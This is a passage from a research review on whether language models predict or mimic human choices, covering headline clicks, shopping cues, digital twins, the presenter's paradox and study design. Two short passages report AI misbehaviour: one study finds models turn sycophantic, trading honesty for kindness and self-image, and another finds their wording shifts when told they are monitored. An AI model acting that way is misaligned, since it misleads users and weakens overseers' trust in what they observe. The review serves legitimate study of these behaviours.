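Qwen3-8B's error with question headlines shows how the first condition can fail. If a model predicts the same click rate for a question and a statement, but people click the question less often, a correction based on that prediction will also treat the two as equal, however much past data it uses.

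The Spotify team tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the team averaged the answers.

| Estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate |
|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 percentage points |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −0.045 |
| Corrected with a straight line | −0.056 |
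| Corrected with boosted trees | −0.072 |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 |

The uncorrected model got the direction right but recovered only 39% of the effect. The two flexible corrections, boosted trees and the random forest, recovered 62% and 68%. The team concludes that these corrections close the gap, but this is true only in the sense that the remaining difference could be due to chance.

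The method averages several of the model's answers because random variation in them makes the corrected effect too small. In the simplest case, the correction recovers a fraction V / (V + N/K) of the true effect, where V is the useful variation in the predictions, N is the random variation in a single answer and K is the number of answers. If V and N are equal, using one answer recovers half of the effect and averaging ten recovers 91%.

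Past tests can show that the conditions fail, but not that they will hold for a new kind of headline or design. The Spotify team therefore recommends a small test with real users when a wrong decision would be expensive or the change is unlike earlier ones. This limits the savings, because people most want predictions for untried ideas.

### Is the gap between words and clicks to blame?

Models learn mostly from text, which contains far more statements about what people like than records of what they click. That could explain why Qwen3-8B favoured question headlines and why training on clicks corrected that preference. The web page experts also fit this explanation, since they agreed on which pages should win but were wrong about what visitors did.

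But it can't be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble with stated preferences. In the design tests, participants said which design they preferred, and GPT-4.1 named their favourite in only 53% of tasks. Training on stated preferences can also help, as it did for the small model in *LLMAdBench*. Clicks may have helped Qwen3-8B because they came from the audience it had to predict, rather than because they recorded behaviour.

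Nobody has compared the two explanations directly. Jung and An surveyed no readers, so we don't know whether people would have made the model's mistake on the same headlines or predicted the clicks well. A new test could show each headline to a random part of a site's audience, record the clicks, and ask other readers from that audience which headline they would click. If those readers favoured question headlines but question headlines didn't get more clicks, the model's error would match the gap between what people say they would click and what they do click. If their answers matched the clicks, the model's error would come from having too little information about that audience.

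## When a model's choices match people's, does it choose for the same reasons?

The evidence so far suggests that models mostly don't choose for the same reasons as people, although the largest test compares models with a theory of human choice and not with people directly. In that test, every model leaned towards the more expensive of two products when the situation suggested a treat, as people do according to the theory. But the theory attributes this shift to a change in people's sensitivity to price and quality, and the models' sensitivity usually didn't change in that way. Models can also match a group's average choice while giving almost no information about which members will choose which option.

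The reasons matter to a researcher who uses a model as a proxy for people, because a proxy is most useful in situations that nobody has tested on people. A model that makes the same choices as people for different reasons may choose differently from them when the situation changes.

### A treat or a routine purchase?

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a $29.99 fishing reel with a graphite body and a $69.99 one with an aluminium body. A sentence before the question suggested either pleasure or practicality, using one of five kinds of cue.

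| What the cue was about | Suggesting pleasure | Suggesting practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | curiosity or a possible upgrade | replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
| Shop | a curated page with staff picks | a comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | a gift card | a regular bank account |
| Justification | a small treat after hard work | an ordinary purchase |
| Focus | what the product would be like to use | completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

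Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five versions of each of 100 products, and had GPT-5.4 score the quality of each description from 0 to 100 without seeing the price. They paired neighbouring versions, showed each pair in both orders, and then varied the prices and descriptions in small steps, which produced about 140,000 questions.

The theory comes from a group of economists that includes Shleifer. It holds that people first match a decision to a kind of purchase they remember, such as a treat or a routine replacement. The match then determines how much attention they pay to price and to quality. A product's value to the shopper is

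value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where α_Q is the weight on quality and α_P the weight on price. The shopper buys the premium version if its extra quality, times α_Q, is greater than its extra price, times α_P.

Suppose the $69.99 reel scores 20 points higher for quality. On a practical errand, Maya gives quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 0.6. The extra quality is worth 20 to her and the extra $40 counts as 24, so she buys the standard reel. When she has a gift card, her weights change to 1.2 for quality and 0.5 for price. The extra quality is now worth 24 and the extra $40 counts as 20, so she buys the premium one.

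Tom also switches to the premium reel when he has a gift card, but his weights stay at 1 and 0.6. Instead, he adds a bonus of 8 to the premium reel, which makes it worth 28 against a cost of 24. Maya and Tom now make the same choice by the same margin. If the shop raises the premium price by $7, the extra cost counts as 23.5 for Maya, who still buys the premium reel, and 28.2 for Tom, who goes back to the standard one. To tell such shoppers apart, researchers have to vary the price and quality as well as the cue.

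### Did the models' weights change?

All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, with 248% more premium choices after the pleasure version, and the payment cue had the smallest, with 36% more. Most of the difference came from the practical cues, because the models already leaned towards the premium product without a cue.

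Sun and colleagues could measure changes in the weights for ten of the models, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue.

| Change after a pleasure cue, compared with a practical one | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts | 26% |
| Only one of these two changes | 62% |
| Neither change | 12% |

If each weight had been equally likely to move in either direction, 25% of combinations would have shown both predicted changes. The models weren't choosing at random, though, since every one of them chose the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality rose. How the cues changed these sensitivities depended on the model and the cue. The shop cue produced both predicted changes in six of the ten models, and the cue about the reason for shopping produced both in none.

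Other results fit the part of the theory about matching a decision to a remembered kind of purchase. Sun and colleagues put eight other shopping problems, without answers, before a question that had no cue of its own. Models chose the premium product 74% of the time when all eight problems suggested pleasure and 49% of the time when all eight suggested practicality. Cues also had the largest effect on products that were not clearly treats or necessities.

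Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the cues. Letting four Qwen 3 models reason before answering produced both predicted changes for the focus cue, which is almost an instruction about what to prioritize. Reasoning had inconsistent effects for the other cues.

### What would people have done?

No people answered these questions. Sun and colleagues compared the models with the theory and earlier consumer studies, from which they borrowed their cues. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 26%, and real shoppers might also have fallen well short of 100%. The conclusion that models and people decide by different mechanisms depends on the theory being right about people in this task.

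The same cue often changed the weights in opposite directions in different models, so many of these models would not have matched people, however people had responded to it. This conclusion is weaker, but it doesn't depend on the theory.

The shift towards premium products may also have a simpler cause than the one in the theory. The prompt described a shopper's situation and asked "Which option should I choose?", so the model was acting as an adviser. An adviser who hears that the shopper doesn't want to overpay should recommend the cheaper product, even if what it would buy for itself hasn't changed. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that models may infer what the user wants from the context.

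### Can a model predict one person's choice?

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then choose between two options. The six choice problems were known from earlier research on bias. In some versions, for instance, one option was to stay in the person's current job. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's choice. The table shows how often it was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

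| Choice | Problem only | With the person's demographic details | With details and earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, one of them risky | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Two restaurants | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or car | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

When given all the information, GPT-4.1 averaged 62% accuracy across the six problems. Pilli and Nallur count the college job problem among those with consistently high accuracy, but its 53% accuracy is close to guessing.

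The earlier conversation improved accuracy on transport and investment choices, but apparently not by revealing anything about the person. Accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text.

GPT-4.1 also exaggerated some of the biases. In the college job problem, the way the options were presented changed people's choices by about as much as a move from 50% to 72%, and GPT-4.1's predictions by about as much as a move from 1% to 99%. Pilli and Nallur report that the model reproduced human biases in 75% of cases, but this counts any case where people and the model both showed a significant bias or both didn't. The college job problem therefore counts as a match, even though the model's effect was much larger.

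A demanding conversation before the choice made people more susceptible to the wording of the transport problem, but made GPT-4.1 slightly less so. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to biases made the conversation affect it in the same direction as people, but also produced a huge bias in the investment problem, where people showed none. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. With the two prompts that didn't mention bias, it matched people on whether a bias appeared in only 33% and 42% of cases.

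### Does knowing more about the person help?

A *digital twin* is a model that predicts a person's answers from a long record of their earlier ones. The Twin-2K dataset has more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. Twins built from it predict answers left out of the record with 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions again.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared these twins with their human originals on 12 classic experiments. In a framing experiment, a change of wording moved people's answers and the twins' answers by roughly similar amounts (0.76 and 0.94 standard deviations). But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.03.

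The twins can easily match people's average effect even when the correlation between each person's answers and their twin's is near zero. Shuffling the twins' answers among people who saw the same wording would leave the average effect unchanged but remove any link between a person and their twin.

The reverse can happen too. The highest of the 12 correlations, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

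### Cross-Centaur

Training on people's behaviour can improve individual predictions. In 2025, Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on human choices from many psychology experiments. The data didn't link the same person's choices across experiments, so Centaur couldn't learn which habits people carry from one task to another.

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, recruited 601 people and assigned each to two of four kinds of task, with three tasks of each kind. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another, and tested it on people whose data were not used in training.

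Asano and colleagues report negative log likelihood instead of accuracy. This is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. A score of 0.80 corresponds to a typical probability of 45%, and 0.88 to 41%. Cross-Centaur scored better than the team's own version of Centaur on all four kinds of task.

To find out how much of this came from knowing the person, they replaced the person's earlier choices with a stranger's.

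| Choices to predict | Similar earlier task, own choices | Similar earlier task, stranger's choices | Different kind of task, own choices | Different kind of task, stranger's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| Risk and delay | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Rules and similarity | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Sharing and cooperation | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.120 | 1.125 |

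A person's choices in one task involving risk or delay helped the model predict their choices in another. When the earlier task was a different kind of task, a stranger's choices worked almost as well as the person's own. Asano and colleagues conclude that the model learns personal tendencies that carry over between tasks, but the results support this conclusion mainly for similar tasks.

The model also gained little on tasks missing from its training. When the team left out each of the 12 tasks in turn, the model beat Centaur on nine of them, mostly by small margins.

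### Do simulated people differ from each other as real people do?

A company that simulates 100 customers may want to know how divided they are as well as what most of them choose. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared the spread of human and simulated decisions in an auction. Forty people played sellers, each setting a minimum price between 0 and 100 in every one of 60 rounds. Three models each played 40 sellers with the demographic profiles of real people.

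| Seller | Average minimum price | Standard deviation of price | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models earned profits similar to people's, but their prices varied only a third to a half as much, and their typical price was different. With ten bidders, people set an average minimum price of nearly 40, while the models stayed between 20 and 26.

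Changing the models' randomness setting made no real difference. Showing the models a person's first 30 rounds and asking them to continue in the same way halved the distance between the simulated and human prices, from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Even then, the models' prices varied less than people's.

These models are old, but newer models' choices may not vary more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models became more deterministic as they became more capable. GPT-4.1 predicted nearly the same choice for everyone who saw the same version of the college job problem. In the design tests, it mostly chose one design when it played individual users.

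Training on human behaviour may restore some of the variety. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, the model's developers reported that its simulated players reproduced the two-peaked distribution seen in people on one task, where some plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded before. Cross-Centaur did less well on a gambling task. Its predictions of how much each person would lose through poor choices had a correlation of 0.84 with the real losses, but they varied less from person to person.

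### Why might a match not carry over to a new setting?

Many ways of choosing produce the same average, as Maya's and Tom's did before the price rose. A match in one setting rules out only those that would have given a different result there.

Some matches are also easy to get, because models often show effects whether or not people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that repeated 156 published studies with models in place of people. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. An effect in a model is therefore weak evidence that people will show it.

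A model's training data may also have described the experiment. The framing and job problems above are well known, and a model that has learned their published results can match people on them without being able to predict people's choices in a new experiment. Only one of 53 studies comparing models with people tested the models on new scenarios.

A model that predicts individual choices accurately can still pick the wrong option, because its errors may differ between the options being compared. Suppose 50% of shoppers buy the premium reel from one web page and 54% from another. A model that is right about 95 of every 100 shoppers on each page could predict 55% for the first page and 49% for the second, and so pick the wrong page.

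Product research shows similar gaps. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out how much each feature matters. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports that simulated participants sometimes match the general direction of people's preferences, but are much less reliable on individual choices, the size of effects and differences between subgroups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT's estimates of what people would pay were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign. Training on people's choices within the same product category corrected the sign of the estimates and made their size roughly correct.

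### Is it enough for a proxy to predict?

A shop can use a model to predict which of two listings will sell better even if the model doesn't choose for the same reasons as shoppers. Similarly, Qwen3-8B picked the winning Upworthy headline in 87% of pairs after training on clicks, and an editor could use those predictions without assuming that the model processes headlines as people do.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) accepts that Centaur may predict behaviour well, but argues that it can't lead to a theory of how people think because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. This is a serious problem for a psychologist looking for an explanation, but not for the shop.

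Accurate prediction is enough when the new cases are of the same kind as the tested ones. Hullman and colleagues describe one way to ensure this. The researcher lists every scenario of interest, such as all combinations of ten prices and five page layouts, and collects human choices for a random sample of them. The researcher then uses part of the sample to find the best prompt and the rest to measure accuracy. The result holds for the whole list, within a margin of error, even if the model has memorised some scenarios or makes systematic mistakes, but it may not hold for a price outside the list.

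The test also has to measure what the user wants to predict. A model that picks the more popular product may not be able to predict how many people will buy it, who will buy it, or which product someone would show others to make a good impression.

How a model chooses matters even to someone who cares only about prediction when the model is used outside the range where it was tested. If people give price less weight when buying a treat and a model doesn't, the model will overestimate how many buyers a price rise would drive away. But similar behaviour can't prove that a model and people share a mechanism, as Sun and colleagues point out, so it can't guarantee that the model will predict a new case correctly.

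The alternative is to ask some people and use the model's predictions to make the result more precise. With the right statistical correction, the model's errors don't bias the estimate. How many human answers this saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals, and the digital twins saved very few. When Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the human answers from the 12 experiments at their original size, the twins couldn't make up for the missing answers in any of them.

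## Do models choose what to show others as people do?

No published study appears to have given people and models the same two artifacts and asked which one they would show to someone else. Experiments with people show that a presenter's choice can differ from what the audience would have liked. For models, there is indirect evidence from which words they choose for someone who baked a bad cake, which films they pick on a person's behalf, and how their writing changes when the prompt mentions an observer.

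People try to shape others' opinions by choosing what to show them, as when they pick a profile photo or decide which projects to put in a portfolio. This is a form of *impression management*, which the sociologist Erving Goffman compared to a stage performance.

### The presenter's paradox

Suppose a freelance writer has two articles to show a client, who would rate one 9 out of 10 and the other 5. If the client adds the ratings, the pair is worth 9 + 5 = 14, and the writer should send both. If the client averages them, the pair is worth (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, and the writer should send only the better one. The writer should still send only the better one if the client gives it more weight in the average. With three times the weight, the average is (3 × 9 + 5) / 4 = 8, still below 9.

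Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) argue in *The Presenter's Paradox* that presenters choose as if their audience will add up the values of an option's parts, when audiences average them. In four of their experiments, presenters chose between an offer or penalty on its own and the same one with a small extra. Other people each judged one version without seeing the other.

| What presenters could add | Presenters who added it | Judgement without the extra | Judgement with the extra |
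|---|---|---|---|
| A free song download, to an iPod with a cover | 11 of 12 | would pay $242 | would pay $177 |
| A 3-star restaurant, to a hotel advertisement with a 5-star pool | 54 of 75 | would pay $109 a night | would pay $92 a night |
| Two hours of community service, to a $750 fine for littering | 25 of 29 | severity 5.8 out of 7 | severity 5.2 out of 7 |
| $15 for textbooks, to a $1,750 scholarship | 32 of 50 | generosity 4.3 out of 7 | generosity 3.3 out of 7 |

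Each time, most presenters added the extra, which made the offers seem worse and the fine milder. In the hotel experiment, presenters also guessed what customers would pay. They expected $99 a night with the restaurant in the advertisement and $93 without it, but including the restaurant lowered what customers would pay. The iPod experiment had only 12 presenters and 42 evaluators, so its $65 drop is very uncertain.

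A customer who reads only about the pool might assume that the rest of the hotel is just as good. This assumption could explain the hotel result without any averaging. It doesn't explain the littering experiment well, because a road sign states the whole penalty, so readers have nothing to guess.

Weaver and colleagues think a presenter considers the items one at a time and keeps each one that is better than nothing, whereas an evaluator forms an impression of the whole. To test this, they told some presenters to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression of it. In the first group, 21 of 27 added the textbook money, compared with 13 of 30 in the second.

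In another experiment, people imagined applying for a directing job after making a 5-star film and a 3-star film. Those who first rated the portfolio with both films expected the employer to prefer the 5-star film alone, while those who first rated the 5-star film alone expected the employer to prefer both. This fits the explanation, but one of the averages in the preprint is 7.06 on a scale that ends at 7, so either the figure or the description of the scale must be wrong.

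### Is it the role or the side-by-side view?

In all four experiments in the table, presenters saw both versions and evaluators saw one. Any difference between presenters and evaluators could therefore come from the number of versions they saw rather than their role. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, varied the two separately. In both roles, people who saw both versions preferred the one with the extra, while people who saw only one rated the two versions about equally.

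If Krüger and colleagues are right, the small extra is mostly wasted rather than harmful, so the writer who sends both articles gains nothing from the weaker one but may not lose much. Presenters would still misjudge their audience, because they compare two versions while the audience sees only one.

In related research, the psychologist Christopher Hsee reported in 1998 that people prefer the option with more when they compare two side by side, but sometimes rate the one with less more highly when they see each separately (the "less is better" effect). *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the SIPS psychology conference, describes a replication with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three experiments for which the summary gives sizes, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the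 originals. The replication found weaker support for the more obvious half of Hsee's finding, that people prefer the option with more when comparing side by side.

An LLM judge that makes pairwise comparisons may be a poor guide to what to show customers, because it sees both options while a customer usually sees only one advertisement or portfolio. The judge could agree perfectly with people who compared the same two hotel advertisements and still recommend featuring a restaurant that doesn't make the hotel more appealing to customers who see only that advertisement.

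### Do people choose their own profile photos well?

White, Sutherland and Burton found in *Choosing face* (2017) that people choose profile photos of themselves that make a fairly good impression, but that strangers choose slightly better ones for them.

They asked 102 students for 12 photos each from their Facebook accounts. Each student rated how likely they would be to use each photo on Facebook, on a dating site and on a professional network. The students then did the same with the photos of a student they didn't know, imagining that they were that person. People recruited online rated how attractive, trustworthy, dominant, confident and competent the person in each photo looked.

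The students' choices correlated with the online ratings at 0.17 on average for their own photos and 0.23 for a stranger's. The gap is small, and in this first experiment it appeared only for the professional network. White and colleagues then showed 432 other people only the photos that students had marked as most and least likely to be used. This time, the photos chosen by strangers made a better impression than the ones students chose of themselves on all three kinds of site. The advantage was clear for trustworthiness and competence but not for attractiveness.

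The students did adapt their choices to the audience. The photos they and the strangers chose for a professional network looked 1.03 points more competent, on a scale from 1 to 9, than the ones they rejected. For the dating site, the difference was 0.23 points.

Students also chose photos that looked good to them. Their choices correlated with their own ratings at about 0.5, both for their own photos and for a stranger's. The problem seems to be that people's impressions of their own photos match other people's impressions less well. Vanity doesn't obviously explain this, because earlier studies found that people overrate both how trustworthy and how attractive their own faces look, yet the strangers had no clear advantage on attractiveness. White and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to tell photos of any familiar face apart.

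The students had already put all these photos on Facebook, so they had probably discarded the worst ones. The results might differ for someone choosing from everything on their phone.

A model that picks a user's photo is in the position of the stranger. If it disagrees with the user, it may still have chosen the photo that other people would like more. *Photofeeler-D3* (2019) describes a neural network, built by a company that sells photo ratings, that predicts how strangers will rate a dating photo. The network isn't a language model. It predicts an audience's reaction, like the models that predict which headline will draw clicks.

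### What would a model tell someone who baked a bad cake?

The closest comparison between models and people as presenters looks at what they say about someone else's work. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues gave models a task that Yoon and colleagues had given to people in a 2020 study. In the task, a speaker is asked for an opinion of a cake, a poem or a presentation. The prompt states the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and offers eight remarks to choose from, consisting of four descriptive words and their negations.

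The theory behind the task is that a speaker weighs three things:

utility = *w*₁ × honesty + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × self-image

Honesty is how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion from the remark. Kindness is how favorable an opinion the listener will infer. Self-image is how well the remark presents the speaker as having a particular mix of honesty and kindness. The weights add up to 1, and the speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher utility.

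Some made-up scores show how the weights work. For a one-star cake, suppose "terrible" scores 9 for honesty, 1 for kindness and 3 for self-image, and "not amazing" scores 5, 4 and 8. A speaker with weights of 0.8 for honesty, 0.1 for kindness and 0.1 for self-image gets 7.6 from "terrible" and 5.2 from "not amazing", and so is more likely to say the cake was terrible. A speaker with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 gets 4.6 and 6.7, and is more likely to say it was not amazing.

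In the 2020 study, people chose remarks with one of three goals in mind. The table shows the weight that best fits their choices and the mix of honesty and kindness they seemed to want to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty).

| Goal | Weight on self-image | Mix projected |
|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be informative and kind | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Be kind | 0.44 | 0.37 |

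According to this theory, about half of what people cared about was how the speaker would look, even when their only stated goal was to inform. People with both goals often described bad work indirectly, with remarks such as "not amazing."

Murthy and colleagues gave the same three goals to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that are now one to two years old. The goals changed the models' choices in a consistent direction, but much more than they changed people's. The models' weight on honesty varied across the goals much as people's did, but their weights on kindness and self-image didn't.

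When instructed to make the listener feel good, every model family put more weight on self-image and less on honesty, and projected a mix that leaned strongly towards kindness. Murthy and colleagues regard this combination as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. When given no goal, models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than those that didn't, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

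A model told to make a good impression may therefore overdo it compared with a person given the same instruction. But the comparison is loose. People judged the work on a scale of zero to three hearts, while the models used one to five stars. In one of the three versions of the task, the model was asked what the speaker "would be most likely to say", which calls for a prediction about someone else. Murthy and colleagues averaged this version with the two in which the model took a speaking role itself. People always had a goal, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' default behaviour.

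The weights also depend on the theory describing the chooser well, and the same problem arose with shoppers' sensitivity to price and quality. Nobody heard the remarks, so the study can't show whether people or models made the better impression.

### When a model chooses on someone's behalf

A person's choices of films, books and Facebook pages can tell us something about them, and people can now let a model make these choices. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when they do.

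The first test used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. It had either no information about the user or a description based on their age, gender, other pages and posts. In both cases, it chose slightly more popular pages than a random pick would have, by 0.21 standard deviations without the description and 0.08 with it.

This experiment can't show whether the model chose as the user would have. The "human" baseline was a random choice between the two pages, because the user had liked both and never chosen between them.

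In the second experiment, 348 people each browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked at least ten items from each. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person, either with no information about them or with a 20-line summary of them based on their past ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how the model's lists differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

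| Measure | Model without information | Model with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the items were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Difference between the items | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Without information about the person, the model chose items that were far more popular than the ones people chose. With the summary, it chose items that were less popular than people's choices, the opposite of the small effect in the Facebook data. So the claim that models push people towards popular choices is well supported only for a model given no information about the person. The summary also made the items on each list more alike.

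People with unusual taste mostly didn't get more unusual lists from the model. The exception was a version that saw other choices the person had made in the same catalogue, especially when it picked all the items at once. The main result resembles that for the digital twins, which could match an average without capturing much about the individual.

These measures describe how popular and varied the lists were, not how often the model picked the same film as the person. The lists were also for the participants' own use. A person who wants to impress a new friend might mention a different film, and a model with access to their private viewing habits could not predict which one unless it also took the occasion into account.

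### Other hints about models as presenters

An older model sometimes added things when removing one would have been simpler. In *More is More* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo had to change the recipe for a cheese sandwich that also contained banana, chocolate or pineapple. It frequently suggested a new ingredient instead of removing the odd one. A presenter with the same habit would add the 3-star restaurant to the advertisement. But the model was editing a recipe, with no audience to impress, and current models may behave differently.

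Models adapt their writing to an audience. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models' wording changed depending on whether the prompt described them as monitored or alone, and compares this with Goffman's distinction between behaviour on stage and backstage. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people and models wrote emails to win over a recipient. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more, and some were curt or showed annoyance. Neither study tested choices between finished texts. If a model also preferred formal, empathetic drafts when choosing between two emails, it would disagree with people who would send the blunter one.

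The Face Game, an online experiment announced in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence to show its face*, comes closest to a direct test. People and AI systems both post profile pictures, and other players judge whether each face looks like a team player's. The AI systems learn from the human players which face to show. However, they generate their own faces, so they don't choose from the same photos as people, and the announcement gives no results.

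### How could a study test it directly?

A direct test needs pairs of artifacts that someone might really have to choose between, such as a portfolio with and without a weaker piece, or two photos of the same person. They should be new, since models may have read about the iPod and the hotel. With 400 pairs, the test could work like this:

1. One group of people sees both artifacts in each pair and says which is better.
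2. A second group sees both and says which they would show to a particular audience, such as a client.
3. The model answers both questions about every pair, with an order swap each time.
4. A separate audience sees one artifact from each pair and rates the person or product behind it.

The audience must see only one artifact. Given what Krüger and colleagues found, an audience that saw both would probably prefer the bigger bundle, as the presenters do, and the test would miss the problem it is meant to detect. A few evaluators should also see one artifact at a time, to separate the effect of the role from that of the side-by-side view.

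The two prompts should be identical except for the question. For example, both should describe the client, and then one should ask "Which portfolio is better?" and the other "Which portfolio would you send to this client?" Other small differences can change the result. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three models that return only choices, scores and probabilities. The agreement of one model, Clef Flash, with people was 23 points lower when it was asked which of two summaries was worse, with the other counted as its favourite, than when it was asked which was better.

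Information about the audience can matter even more. Agrawal and Mamidi told the models that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other. Swapping these figures changed Perplexity Decider's choice on 40% of the pairs of jokes and other short humorous texts, although the researchers had told the model to judge only the texts. If only the presenter prompt described the client's taste, that description, rather than the role, might change the model's choice. Researchers should also repeat each prompt unchanged. In the same study, doing so altered at most about 3% of choices.

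Adding a third question, "Which portfolio will the client prefer?", would separate presenting from predicting. If a model gives the same answer to it as to the presenter's question, the model is treating the choice of what to present as a prediction of what the client will prefer.

### How many pairs and people would it take?

If the model makes the same choice as people on 70% of 400 pairs, the 95% interval is

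1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. This assumes that the pairs are independent. If they all came from ten portfolios, the interval would be wider.

Comparing the two roles takes more pairs. If the model matched people on 75% of pairs as an evaluator and 70% as a presenter, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6 points, assuming the two results are independent. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require about 1,700 pairs.

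A model that ignores its role can also have high overall agreement. Suppose most presenters and most evaluators choose different artifacts on 80 of the 400 pairs. A model that always gives the evaluators' answer would still match the presenters on 80% of all pairs, but on none of the 80 where the roles differ. Those 80 pairs are the most informative, but with so few, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Researchers should also pick these pairs using one sample of people and score the model against another, as He and colleagues did with disputed commit messages.

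The human data would require a few hundred people. With ten people per pair in each role, there would be 8,000 choices, which 200 people could make by completing 40 pairs each. White and colleagues collected about 20 ratings per photo in their first experiment. Collecting the same number for each of 800 artifacts would take 16,000 ratings, or 160 people rating 100 artifacts each. For photos and portfolios, some presenters should choose among their own and some among a stranger's, because White and colleagues found that these choices differ. The model should be compared with both groups.

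The test would score the model as a presenter on its agreement with human presenters and on the audience's opinion of what it chose, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. In the hotel experiment, a model that always advertised the pool alone would have agreed with only 28% of presenters, but by the prices that Weaver and colleagues collected, its rooms would have been worth $16 more a night. That model would be a poor proxy for hotel owners in research, though a hotel owner might want to use it.
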